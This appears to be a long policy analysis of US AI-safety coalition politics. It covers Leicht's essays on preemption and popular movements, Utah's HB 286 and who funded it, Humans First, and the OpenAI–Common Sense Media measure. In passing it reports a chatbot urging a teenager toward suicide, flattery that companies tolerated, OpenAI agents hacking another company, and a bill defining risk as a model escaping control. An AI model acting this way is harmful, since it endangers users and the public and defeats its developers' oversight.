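Leicht reaches a similar conclusion, although he is a prominent sceptic of building a popular movement around AI safety. He expects companies to favour narrow fixes such as age limits and parental controls, because these reduce the pressure for regulation and let a company blame the child or the parents when something goes wrong. He would rather use this opportunity to debate how any persuasive and capable system should treat the people who depend on it. He suggests that government set safety goals and license private bodies to enforce them. If he is right about the companies, frontier safety groups have a reason to take part early,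 since a narrow law could pass without them and end the opportunity for a broader one.

The founder cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent for a law whose scope can grow. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, her father campaigned over the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and a coroner later found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The act that followed was much broader than her case, and ministers and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend parts of it without a new statute. The founder concedes it is unproven that a narrow trigger can lead to rules on frontier models.

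### Votes, standing and a common enemy

McCoy told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He argues that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, that the groups that take part will shape it, and that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Sherman wants "regular people" to make the case in their own communities, rather than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language".

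The founder also has a theory of when having many supporters matters. A much-cited study of nearly 1,800 policy questions found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on what the US government did. The founder thinks this describes quiet, technical issues, on which lobbyists face little opposition, and that money matters less once voters are watching. The founder admits that gun control is the obvious counterexample, because years of public pressure after school shootings did not bring the federal law that campaigners wanted, but replies that guns divide the parties and AI does not. That reply works only while AI stays out of party politics, so these advocates have a strong reason to want allies on both sides.

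The Alliance for Secure AI has pursued such allies. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a promotional article in International Business Times, the group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, describes building bridges to conservatives and liberal activists. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he, Steve Bannon and the conservative organiser Amy Kremer were among more than 60 Trump allies who asked the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. This frontier safety demand came from people whom a Republican White House cannot easily dismiss as opponents. However, the administration was already moving towards reviewing models before release, so it is hard to tell how much difference the signatories' standing made.

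*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute announced in March 2026, is the fullest attempt to unite these causes in one text. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers among the declaration's supporters. Its 33 principles include protecting children from manipulative chatbots and making developers liable for defects. They also include a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that people can keep it safe and under control and the public strongly supports it.

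*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for testing chatbots before release for their effects on mental health, and a separate principle calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems before development begins. But a single clause proposes criminal penalties for executives responsible for either prohibited products aimed at children or catastrophic harm.

McCoy thinks the causes belong together for a political reason. He calls the harms that bring people to protests "symptoms" of "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives". Matthew Raine's complaint about OpenAI's hurried safety testing fits this account, since frontier safety groups also fear that competition will make companies rush.

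The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Story of AI Might Be This* includes a more technical version of the claim, that if developers cannot reliably stop a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old to kill himself, they have little hope of controlling something more capable than any human. This is persuasive where the chatbot did something its developer had tried to prevent. It is weaker where the fault was flattery that the company tolerated because users liked it, since that is a failure to care rather than a failure of control. The political version covers both cases, but a company that answered fully to the public might still build a system it could not control.

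### What evidence could test the argument

Most of these claims are empirical, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of extinction cannot move lawmakers alone | Campaigns on extinction that produce few bills or votes | Lawmakers who back frontier rules without public pressure |
| Harm to children put safety on the agenda | More sponsors for frontier bills after child-safety hearings | Attention that rises mainly after events involving frontier models |
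| The legal tools overlap | Child-safety laws with general testing duties, or that legislators later widen | Laws that stop at age checks and companion features |
| Organised groups supply power | Legislators who change position on frontier rules under their pressure | Allies who go quiet when a frontier bill comes up |
| The harms share a cause | Both kinds of failure following from rushed testing | Companies that protect children well but cannot control their best models |

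Polls alone cannot settle the claim about extinction, because lawmakers often act on issues that few voters rank highly. Whether companies *ought* to answer to the public is a question of political principle that evidence cannot settle.

The argument also assumes, though its advocates seldom say so, that moral advocacy groups will use some of their influence to push for frontier rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. A group satisfied with a law on companion chatbots may have no reason to keep campaigning.

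### Making the case to conservatives

Some safety advocates apply the same reasoning to the American right. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, thought that safety advocates, most of whom lean left, were ignoring potential allies in the party that controlled the government. He spoke in one session of a conference that had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff, and published the text in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

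Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin "survival, education, work, marriage, and religion". He put extinction first but did not dwell on it, because he finds that many people consider it too speculative or distant. He spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of San Francisco, permanent unemployment would end the family as an economic unit, and artificial lovers would make human ones seem unworthy. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and called superintelligence "a false god". He wanted a worldwide halt to its development and a campaign to stigmatise anyone who tried to build it.

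An earlier approach was much friendlier to industry. In *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), described its meetings with Republican lawmakers and staff. The company presented alignment as a way to conserve civilisation's achievements and to beat China, since an AI that America could not control would threaten American sovereignty too. Republicans responded well to explanations of how little developers understand about the inner workings of their models, and to examples of poor security at leading laboratories. They were also receptive to a government research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio acknowledged that it was recommending the kind of work it does itself.

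Both are conservative cases for AI safety, but they support incompatible policies. AE Studio did not want to slow development and used the race with China as its selling point, whereas Miller told his audience that both countries were racing off a cliff. Tailoring an argument to an audience can change the policy it supports as well as its wording, and a coalition recruited with both speeches would split over the first bill to limit development.

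One objection is that it is insincere to talk about marriage to conservatives and inequality to progressives when one's real fear is extinction. The usual reply is that speakers may choose which true things to emphasise, provided they believe them. Miller meets this condition because he holds the values he appealed to. AE Studio advises against "feigning allegiance" and wants more genuine conservatives to make the case. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay from the left, suggests angles that might interest right-wing audiences but rejects pretending to be conservative.

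This reply answers the charge of pretence, but a sincere speaker can still mislead or alienate people. Miller claimed that the big AI companies want people's most intimate relationships to be with machines, but his evidence, the recent push to sell AI girlfriends and boyfriends, supports a much weaker claim about the industry as a whole. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum where Miller posted the text, had expected to applaud the outreach but objected that the talk was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the safety community. Listeners convinced by the talk would distrust many of the people who know most about the problem. Miller answered that stigma was the main social power available and that technical safety work often served to make companies look responsible.

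Humans First dealt with the difficulty by separating its conservative and left-wing supporters. In April 2026 it became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer, and its left-wing side began to form a separate body, which McCoy has since left. Kremer told Transformer (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, 2026) that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters and those on the left disagree about Donald Trump.

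People with different politics can still protest together. At a data-centre protest in New Jersey that summer, the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned from a journalist that Kremer had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Progressives had already written to her because they were worried about Humans First's politics. She kept the protest going by talking only about the data centre, which everyone there had come to stop.

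## The case that joining gains frontier safety groups little

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in a series of essays between September 2025 and April 2026 that broad coalitions on AI survive by leaving subjects out, much as Spaziani's protest did, and that loss of control will be one of those subjects. He wants federal rules on frontier models but doubts that popular allies will help to get them.

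### Blocking a law and passing one

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (about early October 2025), Leicht accepts that the coalition defeated the moratorium but doubts that the same groups could pass a law together. The defeat is the best evidence that frontier safety groups gain from having allies. But the moratorium threatened every group's favourite state law, so each had its own reason to oppose it and they did not have to agree on anything else. To pass a law, they must agree on what goes into it. An organisation whose members worry about their children has little reason to support rules on frontier models if a narrower bill on companion chatbots would satisfy them.

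Some safety advocates were in no hurry to compromise because public hostility to AI was weakening their old opponents, the accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with few rules. Leicht thinks they were wrong to focus on that rivalry. As more voters come to care about AI, he expects both camps to lose influence to people who care mainly about jobs, children or the power of big companies. Safety groups could then be stronger than the accelerationists and still have less say over the law than before.

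In *Seductive Salience*, published on 29 April 2026, Leicht wrote that the anti-moratorium coalition was "showing its predictable fault lines". He cited a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as an example of what popular allies propose. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the bill would halt data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and keep it from raising utility bills. Sanders spoke at length about the threat to human survival when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Transformer concluded that frontier safety was "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI.

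The bill had almost no chance of passing, so it shows what these allies emphasise but not what they would give up in a negotiation. Some safety advocates would also welcome a construction ban, since it could slow the training of frontier models more than a testing rule would. Leicht thinks crude restrictions can backfire, because companies may keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. He concedes that people who think a catastrophe is very likely may prefer an unreliable gain to none.

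### How a frontier clause gets cut

Supporters of joining can answer that a frontier safety group could benefit from a coalition without leading it, by asking for a clause in someone else's bill. For example, a child-safety law might strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, or a law on jobs might make developers disclose more about their business.

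Leicht replies that such a clause would probably not survive the last days of negotiation. Suppose a child-safety bill is a few votes short, and a hesitant senator will support it if the sponsors drop one provision. The sponsors will look for the one that the fewest voters would miss, which is likely to be the frontier clause. The safety group would then need its allies to risk the whole bill for that clause, and Leicht sees "few reasons to believe" that they would.

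Industry money adds to the pressure. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with $100 million, and its funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leicht imagines its staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the money and listing organisations to avoid. Legislators could not safely shun child-safety groups or unions, but few voters would notice if they shunned a frontier safety group. Moral advocacy groups might then find that industry lobbyists leave them alone when no frontier safety group is involved, and start planning without one. Safety donors could spend their own money, but they could not defend every candidate, and many legislators would rather keep all AI money out of their races.

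In 2025 Leicht described this as a danger that had not yet come about. A year later the super PAC was still spending to promote preemption, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

Leicht's reasoning is strongest when the allies gain nothing from the frontier clause, as with a biological weapons provision in a chatbot bill. It is weaker for testing. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media wants safety audits for children's sake, so his organisation would have its own reason to defend them. Leicht came close to accepting this on 8 January 2026 in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, where he warned that negotiators would drop frontier policy that was merely attached to a popular measure, and advised combining the two. For example, a child-safety law could require tests for deception and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user, instead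 of relying on age checks. Removing those tests would then wreck the child-safety law itself. Frontier safety groups could hardly follow this advice without helping to write child-safety bills.

### The trade Leicht proposed

Leicht's earlier plan was for frontier safety groups to bargain directly with accelerationists while the groups could still offer to drop their opposition to preemption. Congress would pass federal rules for frontier models and in exchange override some state AI laws. The plan built on *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that the Foundation for American Innovation published on 2 October 2025.

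Ball's plan would have put into federal law the main parts of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. Leicht did not expect safety groups to risk their alliances for rules that a state had already passed. He thought they would need at least some light testing before release, or basic regulation of the companies that build frontier models. The safety rules would be narrow but strong. Preemption would cover a wider range of subjects, including some where differing state laws were likely to burden companies. Safety groups would also have to resist adding provisions to please their allies.

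Leicht advised both sides to begin talks in private, with the organisations least tied to the coalition opening them. Others could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. NCOSE and Common Sense Media would have good reason to drop a partner that had quietly given up state laws on children. Leicht admits that safety groups would lose some allies by making a deal, but argues that unity alone does not get laws passed. Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. His new job is unlikely to reassure those allies about the origin of the idea.

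A later Congress could also weaken the federal rules but keep the override of state law, which would leave safety groups with neither federal nor state protection. The companies also have to want a deal. Transformer called it "optimistic, if not naive" to bet on expert-designed rules with any force, and suggested that popular anger might be the only way to get extinction risk considered at all. Leicht accepts that if industry refuses every compromise, its opponents have a rational motive to draw more public attention to the issue. In June 2026 the Great American AI Act offered something close to his trade, but some senior Republicans already thought its preemption too narrow, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

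Leicht wants to settle these rules before most voters are paying attention, and he raises the objection that this is undemocratic. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution and then face the voters' judgement. But preemption would restrict state legislators, whom voters also elected.

### Age gates and the political moment

About a week before the preemption essay, Leicht had written more hopefully about children in *AI & Child Safety*. There he objected to narrow fixes, above all age gates, which admit only users who pass as adults. Teenagers lie about their age, open new accounts or wear their parents down. Others move to less careful services, as he says happened when Louisiana restricted pornography sites. When a service is made for children, parents who trust the label stop checking. It is disputed how well age gates have worked, but his argument that they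 let companies shift the blame to families requires only that some children get round them.

His fear that narrow fixes would end the pressure for better ones had not come true nearly a year later, when a Senate committee was still taking up new bills on children and chatbots. Events in California give some support to his view of the industry. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a child-safety bill that the industry had lobbied heavily against, and signed the weaker SB 243 instead, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #138 Part 2*. However, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have procedures for preventing suicide and self-harm content, so even a weak law can put the duty on the company rather than the family.

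Leicht hoped that concern for children would lead to wider rules. He warned that any such rules written only for text chatbots in separate apps might soon be out of date, and he warned against using simple test scores that developers could train their models to achieve.

The two essays are hard to reconcile. One presents child safety as a rare chance to lay the foundations for federal law on frontier AI, while the other argues that rules growing out of popular issues do almost nothing about frontier risk. They are more consistent if the wider chatbot rules he wanted concern manipulation and dependence, and loss of control needs a separate law. He did recommend licensed private regulators mainly for near-term harms, and the preemption essay suggests handling child safety in a parallel bill. But child-safety campaigners would have less reason to cooperate on that bill if the deal had already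 overridden state laws they had worked for.

### Why Leicht opposes a popular movement

Leicht had objected to mass campaigning before either of these essays appeared. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (3 September 2025), he argued that popular movements need stable demands and that AI safety cannot supply them. If campaigners had organised in earlier years around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit on the computing used in training, they would have been left defending an unworkable policy. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction in the same way.

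A safety movement would have to attract members by appealing to people angry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and Leicht expects those members to take it over. He compares such a movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not transfer their support to other issues. The split in Humans First fits his argument only loosely, because the disagreement there was about Trump.

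Leicht also thinks organising would damage existing public support. He believes senators voted against the moratorium because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety donors had paid to build that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as manufactured. Moderates sometimes benefit from having radicals on their side, but only when the public can tell the two apart, which is hard when both have the same funders.

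*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, gives some support to his doubts. Political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. The messages were not about extinction or children, so the result may not hold for those subjects.

He prefers narrow organisations, each with a real constituency, and his model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. That view leaves plenty of room for moral advocacy groups, but it is an argument against frontier safety groups trying to create a mass following or steer someone else's.

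### Alliances that depend on an ambiguous word

Allies may also mean different things by "safety". The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (10 July 2023). It describes an alliance that grows because its members attach different meanings to the same word. They have a reason to avoid defining the word, because a definition would split them. Over about ten years, Critch had asked roughly 30 people what they meant by "consciousness". He recalled 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake and the sense of balance. Most people were surprised by the others' answers, yet almost all of them thought consciousness valuable.

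Critch worked from memory, and readers criticised his method, but the idea does not depend on his count. He listed "safety" and "alignment" as other words that might work this way, but did not argue the point. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is a plausible case, since it does not define "safe". Safety advocates use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, but Ocasio-Cortez also used it to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. NCOSE, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety could all sign a letter asking for safe AI. NCOSE would probably want a product that does not exploit its users, Common Sense Media one that responds well to a suicidal teenager, and the Center for AI Safety one that people can control.

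Groups with different aims can form a coalition without relying on terms that each understands differently. Supporters of the Take It Down Act knew they disagreed about pornography, but the Act defined the images it covered precisely enough that they could still back it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also states its demands on children's chatbots and on superintelligence as separate principles. Allies who agree on definitions early may lose some signatures, but they learn which partners would have left once a bill was drafted. The risk of misunderstanding is greatest for safety advocates who want drastic measures, such as an international halt to frontier development, because supporters who are thinking only of harmful chatbots are unlikely to accept the sacrifices involved.

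### The warning against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety advocates should keep to "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and rules on computing power, and give up "hobby politics", such as public opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress about it but also posts constantly about zoning reform. The essay argues that even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid.

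The essayist's main evidence is climate change. Campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, but the issue still became partisan. Industries that stood to lose spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, the proposed solutions resembled what the left already wanted, and activists took up other left-wing causes. By this account, activists could have avoided only the last of these three factors by showing restraint. A commenter doubted that the pattern holds outside the United States, noting that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, supported action on climate change.

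The essayist wants safety groups to cultivate champions on both left and right, so this is not an argument against coalitions, but it helps distinguish useful joint work from distraction. A frontier safety group that testifies for independent testing of children's chatbots is promoting a tool it needs for its own cause. If it also endorsed a ban on pornography or the Family Policy Alliance's view of gender, it would take up a second cause and probably lose supporters it needs.

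Another commenter thought that avoiding the left had done more harm than partisanship would have, because without the left's suspicion of profit, many people worried about AI had gone to work for the companies building it. The essayist answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes the left an awkward ally for people who fear that AI will be extremely powerful.

### Predictions that events can test

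Leicht's essays contain claims specific enough to check. He presented some as risks rather than forecasts.

| Leicht's claim | When he made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allies against preemption will not defend a frontier clause | Autumn 2025 | A child-safety group that delays its own bill to keep one |
| Industry money may push frontier safety groups out of the coalition | Autumn 2025 | Joint campaigns that last through an expensive election |
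| Frontier risk has no clear route to salience, even after alarming incidents | Autumn 2025 | Voters who raise it without prompting |
| Narrow child-safety laws will reduce the pressure for wider ones | Autumn 2025 | Legislators who pass a narrow law and then extend it |
| Supporters of preemption will try to attach it to a child-safety bill | January 2026 | Proposals for preemption that offer nothing on children |
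| Congress will do little on AI before the November 2026 midterm elections | January 2026 | A major federal AI law before then |
| A short opportunity to legislate will follow the midterms | January 2026 | A new Congress that is content to wait |

He was right about the child-safety bill. By June 2026 the White House was testing support for a package that combined preemption with children's online safety (Loesel 2026, *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*). This supports his view of who has leverage, but it is a problem for his plan, because the accelerationists had found a more popular partner for the trade.

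He was also largely right about Congress, which had passed no law on frontier models, but he did not foresee how much the executive branch would do alone. According to a 2026 commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the White House abruptly created what amounted to a licensing regime for frontier systems, and the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. Neither a popular coalition in Congress nor a deal with accelerationists produced those measures.

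Leicht's claim about salience looks the most doubtful. In September 2026 Paul Barrett, who writes on technology policy, watched his neighbours in suburban New Jersey question their congresswoman about data centres and about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. His *Making Sense of AI Dread?* links their mood to news that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July. One meeting is weak evidence about a whole country, but it counts against Leicht's view that even warning shots would not be enough.

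The outlook for 2027 is uncertain. In 2025 Leicht expected less room for frontier rules after the midterms. In January 2026 he expected a brief chance to pass some kind of AI legislation, though it might contain few frontier rules. In a summer 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that both parties would enter the new Congress feeling they had to act. He thought Trump would sign a bill with broad support because a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute is less sure that Trump would sign. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published ten days after the midterms, he wrote that any heavy regulation members wanted would have to survive a presidential veto. If he is right, the White House will also be able to demand cuts, and a frontier clause will need defenders there as well as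 in Congress.

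## Who pays for and who drafts child-safety AI bills

A clause on frontier AI models should be harder to cut from a bill that people already want for other reasons. In early 2026 two organisations worried about severe AI risks backed such a bill in Utah, and opponents accused them of using children as cover for rules on large models. Child-safety campaigners meanwhile accused AI companies of using child safety to obtain weak laws. Both accusations concern who paid for and wrote the bills, so they can be partly checked against bill texts, lobbying records and news reports.

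### A Utah bill with two purposes

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 on 19 January 2026. The version that went to the House floor, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

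Each of these companies would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

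The bill would also have required a child protection plan from any developer whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan would have had to cover any chatbot behavior that, in a person, the law would treat as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress to a child. This test avoids the problem that a chatbot's harmful words may have no human author to prosecute.

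Developers would also have had to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a model, report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and report every three months on the dangers of models they used internally. The bill protected employees who raised concerns, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It did not set a safety standard for models. Fiefia told a House committee that he was only asking companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

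The committee approved the bill eight to none on 27 January, according to a notice from the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), whose one sentence of argument calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported that officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any change that would satisfy them. The bill never got a floor vote, and the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 shows it filed among the failed bills on 6 March.

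Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026).

### The Dossier's accusation

The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, made the fullest case against the bill's supporters. *The AI Safety Racket* describes HB 286 as the work of a network tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. It names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major Democratic donor, as the source of the money. In its account, the network finds a sceptical Republican, presents a rule on large developers as help for children, pays for polls, hires local Republicans and acts before anyone asks about the funding.

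The main backers were Encode and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that lobbies for laws against severe harm from advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported independently on both, so readers can check much of The Dossier's story against it.

| The Dossier's claim | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 five days before he introduced the bill | The Washington Examiner reports the payment on 14 January, and the bill carries the date 19 January |
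| The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House to lobby | The Washington Examiner reports the same of Greg Curtis |
| Moskovitz's network funded the campaign | Unproven. The Secure AI Project's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, worked for seven years at Moskovitz's main grant-making body, but the group does not name its donors |
| The text closely follows SB 53, California's law on frontier developers | Axios also noticed the likeness, but SB 53 has nothing like the child protection plan |
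| The child-safety language was "mere window dressing" | The child protection plan is a binding duty with the same penalties as the public safety plan |
| The bill came to "the edge of passage" | It won one committee vote and no floor vote in either chamber |

The Dossier is therefore right about the donation and the hired help, but its claim about what the money bought is weaker. An analyst at the Secure AI Project had registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, three months before Encode's donation, so work on a bill had probably begun by then. Campaign donors also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Fiefia told the Associated Press that he had been disturbed by what he saw at Google while managing a team that helped companies adopt its early AI model. He kept campaigning on AI after the White House intervened, and in June he beat the sitting state senator, Daniel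 McCay, in a Republican primary.

The claim that supporters hid the bill's real purpose is partly wrong. The launch release, carried in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, begins by stating that the bill would guard against "the most severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and it describes the Secure AI Project as a group concerned with severe harm. Anyone who read the release or the bill would have known that the legislation was about more than children.

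Some allies described the bill more narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a summary for the Utah PTA, highlights the effect of AI products on children. ARI criticised the White House for opposing a "kids" safety bill, though ARI also mentioned cybersecurity. In the supporters' poll, 90% of Utah voters favoured making developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children". A voter who cared only about children would have said yes, so the result doesn't show how many wanted the rules on catastrophic risk.

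McCay, the senator Fiefia defeated, told the Associated Press that the bill went beyond child safety and would have driven AI companies out of Utah (*Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, 2026). His objection to the bill's text is a better argument against it than the donors' politics.

Both groups replied to the Washington Examiner. Adam Billen of Encode said it had worked with policymakers and "survivor parents on both sides of the aisle" to help craft policy in Utah, and had supported Senator Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said his group was proud to work with both parties to protect "children and the public". Neither man disputed the funding. Billen also confirmed that Encode helps with drafting, which is common in state legislatures, where members have few staff.

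### How the child-protection clause came out

Encode and the Secure AI Project ran similar campaigns elsewhere, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). In Nebraska, they hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March, while a Republican introduced a bill much like Fiefia's. In Tennessee, they run the group Tennesseans for AI Safety, although they are based in Washington and San Francisco.

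A shared template would explain why seven of the ten elements that HB 286 requires in a public safety plan reappear in its child protection plan in nearly the same words. The other three cover the decision to release a model, the security of its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its use inside the company. Someone seems to have started with a law on catastrophic risk and adapted it for children.

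A small company selling romantic chatbots to teenagers would have had no duties, because the bill's thresholds were set to cover builders of frontier models. The companies it did cover would have written their own plans, and families would have had no right under the bill to sue over a failure. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) sets out Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots. According to Cabrera, that bill would require hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot is not human, and would bar chatbots from producing sexual content or encouraging self-harm when talking to minors. Its rules are closer than the first bill's to what Common Sense Media had asked the Senate for.

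The companion bill passed the House while HB 286 was stuck. The House Speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters that the companion bill would "for sure" go ahead, but that he understood the administration's concern about states legislating on national security. A White House official similarly told NPR (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child-safety measures. If the clauses on children were meant to protect the frontier clauses politically, they did very little. Legislators separated the two subjects easily because Fiefia had already given them a bill on children alone.

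But dropping the frontier clauses would not have guaranteed success. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill that included parental controls on minors' use of AI. It passed the state Senate, but the House Speaker then refused to take it up, telling reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

The Dossier also theorizes that HB 286 was meant to serve Anthropic, a supporter of SB 53. This is doubtful because the bill's thresholds would have exempted smaller companies and burdened Anthropic along with its largest rivals. Yandle's bootleggers, by contrast, gained from a law that burdened only their competitors. Anthropic might still gain if its existing safety plans met the law and a large rival's did not. The advantage would be small, since most AI companies have already promised to write such plans, according to the bill's launch release.

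### Humans First and its founders

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a similar accusation against Humans First. It reports that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, incorporated the group in California and set up a lobbying arm two months later. According to the article, the group's website did not mention either of them. Joe Allen of the *War Room* podcast co-founded the group and later became a senior fellow.

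Other reporting supports the outline of this account. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) also traces Humans First to effective altruists, and raises the question of whether its conservative chair, Amy Kremer, was "the witting or unwitting conservative face" of their movement. Transformer reported that the group recruited Kremer in 2026 to help it reach conservatives, while it still called itself nonpartisan. The names of its two incorporators come only from The Dossier.

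The evidence on funding is weaker. The Dossier reports that Moskovitz's grant-makers have given more than $12 million to the Center for AI Safety, which has plenty of other work to pay for. The article does not document a payment to Humans First from the grant-makers or the center. It is reasonable to suspect that the center's staff or donors helped start the group, but the $12 million does not measure how much they gave.

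Kremer responds to doubts about her role by citing her record as an organiser. She told Transformer that AI companies see her as a threat because she has built movements "time and time again". Conservatives with their own standing also joined the group. Its Florida director, Alice Rothbauer, was vice chairman of a county Republican Party, according to Spitfire News.

The group's later history is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was a front. It became wholly conservative under Kremer in April 2026, and in October it published a platform. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) calls it an "America First AI Policy" platform. Many frontier safety groups favour export controls, but they do not usually demand visa restrictions, and the field employs many immigrants. If the founders meant to influence conservatives from behind the scenes, they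 seem to have lost control within months. The Dossier itself accepts that the fears Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck have about AI may be sincere.

### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

On 9 January 2026, ten days before Fiefia introduced his bill, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they would drop their competing California ballot measures and jointly back one. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* called this a surprising turn. Months earlier, OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed.

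The joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would require companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and from advertising aimed at children, and give parents more control. Independent auditors would check companies' safety every year, and the state attorney general would enforce the rules. In January the backers had not yet collected enough signatures to put it on the November ballot.

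Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the partnership with Common Sense Media appealed to the company because the group has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He said trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license". OpenAI was facing several lawsuits at the time, including four that blamed ChatGPT for suicides. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said he would use whatever strategy got protections into law.

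Each side gave up its own measure and made a further concession. OpenAI accepted outside audits and a duty to identify minors. Common Sense Media publicly allied itself with a company it had been fighting and that grieving families were suing. The joint measure includes much of the age checking and compulsory testing that Common Sense Media's witness had asked the Senate for in September. It relies on the attorney general to enforce liability.

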